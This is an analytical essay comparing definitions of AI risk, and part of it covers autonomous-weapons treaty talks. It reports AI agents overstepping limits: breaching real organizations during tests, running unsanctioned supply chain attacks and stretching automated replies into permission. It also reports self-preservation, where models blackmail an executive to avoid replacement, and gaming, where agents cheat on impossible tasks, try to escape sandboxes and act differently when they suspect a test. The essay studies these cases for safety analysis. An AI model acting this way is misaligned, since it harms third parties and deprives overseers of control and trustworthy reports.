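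Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during its own hacking tests. A misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three different models were involved. This is some evidence that the setting mattered, since the breaches were not limited to one model, but all three models came from the same company and may share tendencies.

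A similar mistake gave OpenAI models internet access during a test by Irregular, a security company that partners with OpenAI. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. Like the agent at PocketOS, they may have misidentified the environment they were in. If so, better isolation would have prevented the harm, even if nothing was wrong with the models' aims.

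The table gives the answers that the published accounts support. The answers for Anthropic's tests are based on Help Net Security's brief description. A dash means the account doesn't contain an answer.

| Incident | Less time alone | Better alignment | Better oversight | Better-secured setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Probably fewer agents on the message board | No cheating when a task was impossible | A warning more than a day earlier | Less reason to cheat, and more barriers to cross |
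| AISI's July test | — | Agents stay within the task without a specific warning | Staff could have blocked the actions as they happened | No access to the people the agents targeted |
| Anthropic's tests | — | — | — | No access to real organizations |

In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed another breach, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. Help Net Security's account doesn't give the agent's task or the cause of the breach, so it doesn't show which change would have helped. The portal's security evidently failed, but the agent may also have ignored instructions or lacked supervision.

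The setting column is the only one with an answer in every row, which looks like strong support for the context view. Part of the reason may be that investigators find it easiest to identify faults they know how to fix. An engineer can point to a connection that should have been closed, but the source of a model's tendencies is much harder to locate. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell the models, so a misconfigured test is a more comfortable explanation for them than a defective product. (OpenAI does accept that its models were misaligned.)

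### The same test with different models

AISI's July test, which also allows a comparison between models, involved 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
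| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Chance would produce a gap at least this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left messages and accounts online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to break the rules would be.

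The comparison also assumes that the models faced the same conditions. If more of the faulty prompts went to Mythos 5, part of the gap would be due to the setting. The other five models had no violations in their 44 runs, but by the statistical rule used earlier for Osogami's tests, that result is consistent with a true rate of nearly 7%.

AISI then built a test that simulated the summer's incidents, without access to any live systems. The test measured how often a model carried out a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. AISI switched off the classifiers designed to block such activity. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

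This is better evidence that the choice of model matters, since the models faced the same simulated situation. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. Astra might have attacked more freely because nobody could get hurt, or held back because it expected testers to be watching. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, cites a lower figure of up to 12% from AISI's evaluation, for when it was unclear whether the internet was in scope. The two figures presumably cover different conditions.

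### Aims or capability

A more capable model may complete more attacks because it tries more often or because it succeeds more often when it tries:

**share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds**

If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Astra would have to succeed in about 97% of its attempts to produce successful attacks in 29.2% of runs, and Sol would have to succeed in 21% of its attempts to reach 6.3%. The whole difference would then be due to capability. If both models succeeded in 90% of their attempts, Astra must have tried in about 32% of runs and Sol in 7%, and the whole difference would be due to how inclined they were to attack.

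The evidence is mixed on how much of the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test comes from capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra succeeded in 100% of short challenges on finding and exploiting software flaws, and Sol in 85%. A gap of that size would explain very little of the difference in AISI's test, where Astra's rate was 4.6 times Sol's. But AISI later found a much larger gap on a hardened simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while Sol failed every time. If a supply chain attack is hard for Sol in the same way, capability could explain the whole difference in AISI's earlier test.

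The models were assigned to break into that network, so the December test measured their capability, not any tendency to exceed instructions. No defenders responded to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result still matters for the context view, because people who rely on barriers around a model have to consider that a model released in September could get through some that stopped its predecessor.

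The models' inclinations probably differed as well. Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than Sol did, including some well within Sol's abilities, such as creating fake identities and using fake accounts to post comments that disputed accurate security reviews. Only the share of runs in which each model made an attempt would show how much of the difference comes from inclination.

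Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. Someone worried about alignment will think Astra was looking for an excuse. An attentive supervisor could also have answered "no", so Astra might do less harm than its score suggests in a company where people read its questions. The earlier example of a system that defers to its user depended on an informed answer, which Astra didn't get in this test.

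In OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaved more safely than Sol, the opposite of AISI's result. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic web browsing and office work. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that serious misbehavior was also about half as common in Astra in simulated coding work. A company trying to choose the safer model would therefore reach a different answer depending on whose tests it used.

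Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, offers a possible explanation, quoted in the AI newsletter Transformer. He says that when particular bad behaviors fall from a high rate to almost zero, developers may be covering up specific problems without fixing the drives behind them. If so, Astra would behave well in situations that resemble its training and badly in others. Alternatively, Astra may really be better behaved in ordinary work, while very difficult hacking tasks bring out a different tendency. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

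### The same model in different settings

The agents in the Hugging Face case had tasks of very different difficulty, so their behavior on harder and easier tasks can be compared. OpenAI's test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

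OpenAI had not given the hard tasks to worse-behaved agents, so something about the tasks must explain most of this difference. Impossibility may not be the only cause, because agents also work longer on problems they can't solve, and working longer made them more likely to join. AISI describes another test, made impossible by mistake, in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' own infrastructure. But such behavior does not require an impossible task, because in some runs in AISI's July incident, the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

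OpenAI also created a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products instead of the simpler instructions used to evaluate research models. OpenAI's report doesn't name the model it tested, and the company had shut down the main model from the incident by 25 July, so the product instructions and software might not help the research model as much.

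The setting made a hundredfold difference, while models in AISI's tests differed four- to sevenfold. These figures may not show that the setting matters more, because the size of an effect depends on how widely the testers vary each factor. AISI compared leading models that companies had trained to behave well, while OpenAI compared bare research conditions with a finished product. Comparing a well-trained model with one trained to steal data might make the model look more important. The effect of written instructions also depends on whether the model follows them. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' experiment, the same instructions transformed one model's behavior and had no effect on another's.

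AISI also rewrote Astra's instructions to state more clearly that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Clear instructions can help a lot, but they don't guarantee that a model will stay in scope.

An older Anthropic experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), varied the setting to find out what provokes deliberate harm. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

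Some models still chose harmful actions when they faced only a threat of replacement, or only a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans. When the researchers removed both, none of the models did. Telling the models not to behave this way made harm less common but didn't prevent it. The setting therefore determined whether any model did harm, but the model mattered too, because different models behaved differently under identical pressure.

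In another version, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether it was in a test. It committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that tests can understate a danger, but the comparison is imperfect because the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever made it suspect a test may also have made it less likely to commit blackmail.

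The scenario was artificial, with an unusually convenient secret and few harmless ways for the model to achieve its goal. The models are also well over a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. However, the behavior is no longer confined to fictional companies. AISI says its July incident was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

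### When a faulty setting changes the model

A model acquires its tendencies in a setting too, during training, so the model and its setting are not as separate as the comparisons so far suggest. OpenAI found that some training tasks could not be completed as intended because tools or internet access were missing. In one case in May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it tried and failed to break out to get them. In other cases, agents succeeded by breaking the rules and were rewarded, which made them more likely to do it again.

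OpenAI's later review of one training run behind the research model showed that this kind of probing increased as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The impossible tasks in July may therefore have triggered behavior that broken tasks in training had helped create.

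A rise in rule-breaking during training doesn't prove that the broken tasks caused it, since the model was also becoming more capable. To find out, OpenAI could train a second copy with those tasks repaired and compare the two. If the second copy broke fewer rules, the repair would be an alignment measure as well as a change to the setting, because its improved behavior would carry over wherever people used it.

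## Which catastrophes each view would miss

The damage from the breaches of 2026 was limited, so engineers could study them and repair what had failed. A catastrophe may leave nobody able to do that, so people have to judge a definition of risk partly by harms that haven't happened yet. They can describe a route to large-scale harm and ask whether someone using the definition would flag it in advance, either by rating the system as dangerous or by calling for a safeguard that blocks the route.

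### A weapon made with a chatbot's advice

Someone who sorted systems by autonomy would rank a chatbot that only writes text among the safest, even if a person with no laboratory training could use its advice to grow a dangerous virus and then release it. On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, the chatbot's user is an operator who does nearly all the work. Osogami's limit on consecutive actions never applies because a person steps in after every answer.

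*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how much chatbots help people with little or no laboratory experience. The 153 participants spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, using a harmless virus for tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received a protocol or instructions on which materials to use.

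The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, although chance could explain even that gap. The models often suggested wrong sequences for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

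These results are less reassuring than they look. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but only nine people did, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut novices' success rate from 6.6% to about a quarter of that, or raised it to about 17%. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

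Whether the alignment view counts the chatbot as a risk depends on whose intentions the model should follow. A model aligned only with its user would help, while one aligned with its developer or with society should refuse. Refusal is harder if most of the questions are about general biology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The context view does poorly if context means the chatbot's own setting, because a student's laptop is not a high-stakes environment and the chatbot has no permissions to restrict. It does better if context means the place where the harm would occur, since companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Screening protects people, but it doesn't show which chatbots are dangerous. To find that out, someone has to measure capability, as in the trial, and none of the three views puts capability first.

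### Attacks that people direct and AI carries out

A person with harmful aims can also have an AI agent do the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case, which the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The attackers had tricked it into treating the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm.

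If those percentages measure the labor saved, the attackers did 10 to 20% of the work, and the same team could run five to ten times as many operations as before. (Anthropic's figure may measure something else, such as the share of steps.) The autonomy view explains this increase in scale well, but not why people chose to attack these organizations.

Defining risk by human control would miss this campaign, because the attackers never lost control of Claude. Claude's aim may not have been wrong either, if it believed what they told it. It didn't know whether the targets had agreed to a test, and that information lay outside the model, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. A service that required proof of consent before any intrusion might have stopped the campaign, but this check wouldn't help against attackers who run a copied model on their own computers.

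In GTG-1002, people supplied the intent and AI did most of the work. The harm depended on both, so a rule aimed at either one could have reduced it.

### A coup with obedient AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use such systems to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

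Their argument begins with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and either group may refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI systems replace 18 of the officials, it rises to 0.9^2, or 81%. Real officials influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but replacing officials still leaves fewer people who could refuse to take part or expose the plot.

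Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could remove this protection. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally instead of to their institution. Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI that is hard to detect. A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

In principle, the alignment view covers a secret loyalty, because the system is working against the people officially responsible for it. In the other two cases, the system may have no fault. It follows orders, its aims match those of the people in charge, and they can switch it off whenever they like. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* joked that alignment would seem to be working if AI systems took over a country on someone's instructions and handed that person the power.

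This is the hardest case for defining risk by human control, because the plotters fully control the system. Defenders of the definition can reply that control must be accountable and shared, so that the people who direct a powerful system answer to others who can overrule them, and no small group holds it alone. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that fit this reply. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share access with several stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

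The reply is good, but it changes what people who hold the alignment view have to examine. Whether control is accountable depends on courts, elections and company boards, so no test of the system or its off switch can establish it. Giving more people access to a powerful system also makes it more likely that one of them wants to build a weapon with it.

Accountability may require some disobedience too. If soldiers protect a country by refusing unlawful orders, an AI that replaces them would have to refuse some orders. But people who fear that an AI will have the wrong aims worry about systems that resist their operators. A possible compromise is a system that may refuse to act but never resists being switched off or retrained, although plotters with enough time could retrain it to obey.

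The autonomy view does better here than in the chatbot case because a limit on autonomy would keep people in jobs where their refusal matters, though it would do little about plotters who use AI only for advice. Stix and colleagues' version of the context view counts the military as a high-stakes setting, but it would fail here because it relies on the deployer, who is the plotter in this case, to restrict the system.

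The LessWrong commenter also thinks an attempted coup could make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their systems with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If so, reducing the risk of a coup would also reduce a risk that proponents of the alignment view take very seriously.

### Many acceptable delegations

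People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems until the result was an existential catastrophe. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without hostile AI or a single transformative advance. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them content. If AI did most of the work and its owners paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken, even if every employer who automated a job had made a sensible choice.

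*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this that ends with people losing so much paid work that they can't afford basic necessities. It classifies the risk as unintentional and spread over many agents, with no single event as the cause.

The steps can each look acceptable even when they add up to a large change. Suppose that each year people hand over 5% of the important decisions they still make, and a reviewer approves because 5% is a modest change. After 30 years, people make 0.95^30, or about 21%, of the decisions they started with, although the reviewer never saw a year that was much worse than the one before.

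All three views tend to miss gradual disempowerment because they usually examine one system at a time. Many of the systems involved could have low autonomy on paper, with a person signing whatever the software recommends. Each could do exactly what its user wants, as in the "passive" loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set aside. Each could also run in an ordinary office with sensible permissions. The state of vulnerability that Stix and colleagues describe does build up across society, but it needs a trigger to cause a loss of control, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without one.

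Someone could adapt the autonomy view by measuring what share of an economy's decisions people make. This would be difficult, because decisions differ in importance and people have long delegated some of them to machines. It is hard to say when useful automation becomes disempowerment.

The scenario also has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and finds that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled, people would have time to notice what they had lost and might take decisions back, as voters sometimes do when they dislike a privatization. The best answer is that people need influence to reverse a delegation, and they would be losing that influence. For now the case for the scenario rests on argument, and Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection.

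### Simple programs that react to one another

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. The Dow Jones index was down by almost 1,000 points at its lowest. In a joint report that September, the US market regulators described the role of one investor's program, which was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

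High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program with this rule sells 900 in the next minute. If other programs then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though no new long-term buyers have appeared. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Economists still dispute how much this one program contributed.

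None of these programs was close to intelligent, so a test of their capabilities would have given no warning. The autonomy scales give them conflicting ratings. The selling program belongs at the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' table because it followed a fixed rule, but near the top of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale because no person approved its trades. Each program did more or less what its owner had asked. The investor presumably didn't want to sell into a collapsing market, but an alignment test on a calm day wouldn't have revealed the problem.

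The context view does best. Financial markets are complex and fast enough to count as a high-stakes setting, and Stix and colleagues' playbook covers cascading failures. But a firm that checked only its own program's permissions would have found nothing wrong. The feedback came from the market as a whole, so the exchange was better placed to stop it than any single firm.

The flash crash was not a catastrophe, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. A similar loop among systems that run power grids or military alerts might do irreversible damage. This extrapolates from one market, but such a loop requires only fast systems that respond to one another, and companies are now deploying many more of them.

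### An escape before release

A system could escape control while its developers are still training or testing it, for instance by copying its weights to a computer outside the laboratory. The breaches of 2026 showed that agents can get out of test environments, but not that they can stay beyond their developers' control.

Korzekwa raised this case against product rules, and the timing of tests matters greatly here. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days and tests it only on the last day. If the model becomes able to break out on day 60, the company is unaware of the danger for 30 days. Weekly tests would shorten this to a week at most, provided they detect the ability.

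The alignment view covers this route most directly, because the argument from wrong aims applies wherever a system runs, though a system that hides its aims could pass every weekly test. The autonomy view would cover a training run in which agents work for hours unattended, but only if someone applies its scales inside the laboratory. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's certificates, for example, would be issued only once the agent was working. The context view covers the route only if its proponents count a laboratory as a deployment context.

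### Counting human and AI causes

No one has counted how often people or AI systems cause harm, which makes it harder to decide which of these routes deserve attention. The nearest thing is a database at MIT, *The AI Risk Repository*, in which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collect risks from published frameworks and code them by cause. Their March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and they could code 1,480 of those risks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, uses the same codes for 988 incidents, but software assigned the codes.

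| Code | Share of risks in frameworks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 42% | 699 (71%) |
| Caused by humans | 38% | 281 (28%) |
| Other or unclear cause | 20% | 8 (1%) |
| Before deployment | 13% | 22 (2%) |

The incident column attributes far more incidents to AI than to people, but the code records only the main cause as the description presents it, and "AI" includes cases where a system generated harmful content. The database also codes 416 incidents as intentional. At least 127 of these must be coded as caused by AI, even if the rest include all 281 human-caused incidents and all eight unclear ones. Many of the 127 are probably frauds in which software faked a voice and a person chose the victim. GTG-1002 poses the same problem, because a coder has to choose between the people who directed the attack, the AI that carried out most of it, and a leftover category.

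The framework shares reflect what people write about, so they can change even if the risks don't. In 2024, when the repository held 777 risks from 43 documents, MIT Sloan gave the split as 51% AI and 34% human. The later figures differ because Slattery and colleagues added frameworks. A risk that ten frameworks mention can appear ten times, and an entry for plagiarism counts as much as one for a pandemic because the repository doesn't record likelihood or severity. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. The repository also has no code for how autonomously a system acts or where people use it, so the counts can't be used to choose between the three views.

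The repository is more useful for finding gaps. On average, a framework covers only eight of the 24 types of risk that Slattery and colleagues distinguish. Only 7% of frameworks cover risks from interactions among AI systems, the category closest to the flash crash. The closest match to an escape from the laboratory is an AI system that causes harm before deployment as an expected result of pursuing a goal, and fewer than 2% of the coded risks fit that description. Slattery and colleagues warn that a focus on deployed systems may lead people to miss threats from development itself. We can't tell from the counts alone whether such risks were overlooked or were considered and judged unlikely.

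### The answers compared

The table gives the answer for each view as its proponents usually apply it, and notes where a broader version would do better. The view with the most favorable answers isn't necessarily the best, because nobody knows how likely each route is, and one missed catastrophe could outweigh several caught ones. Gradual disempowerment is the only route that all three views miss. An inspector who combined the views but still examined one system at a time would miss it too.

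| Route | Autonomy | Alignment and oversight | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon made with a chatbot's advice | No, since the system takes no action | Partly, if the developer's or society's intentions count | Partly, through defenses such as DNA screening |
| Attack directed by people and carried out by AI (mixed case) | Partly: the scale, but not the intent | Partly, if someone checks what the user claims | Partly, if the service demands proof of consent |
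| Coup with obedient AI | Partly, where AI replaces people who could refuse | Only secret loyalties, unless control must be accountable and shared | Partly, but the plotters set the limits |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, unless someone measures delegation across society | No, since each system does what its user wants | No, since each setting looks ordinary |
| Fast interaction among simple systems | Depends on the scale | Mostly no, though an automatic pause can help | Yes, if the review covers the whole market |
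| Escape before release | Partly, if the scales apply inside laboratories | Yes in principle, but tests may miss it | Only if a laboratory counts as a context |

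## How weapons talks, laws and company rules draw the line

Diplomats, lawmakers and companies have to write rules before anyone knows how likely each of these routes to catastrophe is. Inspectors must also be able to tell whether somebody has followed a rule, and it should be hard to comply without improving safety.

### Two ways to define an autonomous weapon

Governments have argued for more than a decade about how to define an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense defines it by function in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, because they can still fire without the operator's input. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let people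 exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate.

This definition depends little on how intelligent the weapon is. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), some autonomous weapons use no AI. A person may make every targeting decision for a remotely operated drone, but whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

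Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, puts human control first. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

The two approaches can lead to different judgments of the same weapon. A warship's gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself is autonomous under the directive. But the crew may have meaningful control over it if they switch it on only during an attack, know what its radar will treat as a missile, and keep it off when civilian aircraft are near. The gun might also meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions.

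Another system might propose targets in a city while a soldier approves one every two seconds. Under the directive, this system would not count as autonomous because it can't fire without his approval, even though he has very little control. A manufacturer could therefore take a weapon out of the autonomous category by adding an approval button. The button may give little protection, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

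### How the wording changed in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft called the rolling text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Governments could accept this wording without agreeing how much control people must have. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later asked them whether the laws of war always required human judgement and control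 while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise them indirectly, for instance beforehand.

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) kept the phrase, with "judgement" now before "control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had moved the phrase from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. This arguably made it look like a new demand, which governments would be freer to refuse.

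In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation argued that existing law requires no fixed standard of control, and that such a standard could restrict legitimate military capabilities. An inspector would find good faith very hard to check, because it depends on what the operator was thinking.

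By September, governments were arguing about word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" clearly describes only the judgement. Unofficial machine transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show why some governments cared. Israel's delegate said the old order encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. The British delegate said human control is only part of the controls an armed force needs. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the change. Panama's delegate argued that human control also helps to establish who is legally responsible if a weapon commits a war crime.

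A related proposal was that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for anyone to intervene. The delegate added that constant human control seems to contradict the idea of autonomy. Human control over each decision does contradict it, but people could still control where and when they switch the system on.

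The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, based its position on this second kind of control. Its delegate said the law doesn't necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in a particular attack. They can do this by limiting the operation's targets, area, time and scale. The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge or a school can become a lawful target because of how soldiers use it and become protected again when they leave, and a weapon may not detect that change even if it can identify the building.

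Limits on a weapon's search area and duration could greatly affect how many civilian vehicles it encounters. Suppose one weapon searches 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes and another searches 1,000 square kilometres for 24 hours. The second covers 100 times the area for 72 times as long, so if civilian vehicles enter both areas at the same rate per square kilometre, it will encounter about 7,200 times as many.

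An inspector with access to the mission settings could check such limits much more easily than the quality of an operator's judgement. But the draft set no maximum area or duration, as the ICRC acknowledged, so an army could comply by setting very wide limits. Canada's delegate did not regard the measures as all being required, whereas the ICRC insisted that they were all necessary.

### What the experts agreed

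The experts finished their report during the night of 4 September. In a working paper the month before, the ICRC (2026) had called the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon workable and urged governments not to weaken it. According to a United Nations machine transcript, the chair said the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", whatever its purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition by selling a weapon as a surveillance drone with a secondary attack mode.

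The chair also explained how the definition depends on who chooses the target. If the people planning an attack have identified a particular military formation, it counts as a specific group of targets. If they tell the weapon to attack tanks in general and it decides which ones, the weapon falls within the definition. The distinction is clear on paper, but whether a weapon can attack by itself depends on its software. Two drones may look identical when only one has that code, and an update could quickly remove the difference.

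To check this, an inspector might need to read the code. In the same session, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. She also said the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. Türkiye joined the consensus on that understanding, so an inspector can infer little from its agreement to the wording about what it would accept in practice.

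Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final report. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows Austria's delegate making a similar complaint about late deletions by a few delegations. The experts did keep a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

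Rules that aren't yet law are hard to word, as one deletion shows. The December draft included a paragraph directing states not to manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons they cannot use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair removed it because some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties.

By then, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty. Seventy of them were members of the convention, about 55% of its membership, but the convention decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

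The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

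The governments use similar language about human control but disagree on substance. Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate also called human control important, but said each state should decide what form it takes, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If each state can choose its own form of control, an outside inspector has no common standard to check it against.

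### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but it combines the same ideas for civilian ones. Its definition of AI includes systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which helps to separate AI from ordinary software but does not make a system high-risk. A system is high-risk mainly because of its intended use. The high-risk category includes uses in areas such as employment, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

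Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the evidence discussed earlier suggests that awareness of this bias and a second reviewer may not add much protection.

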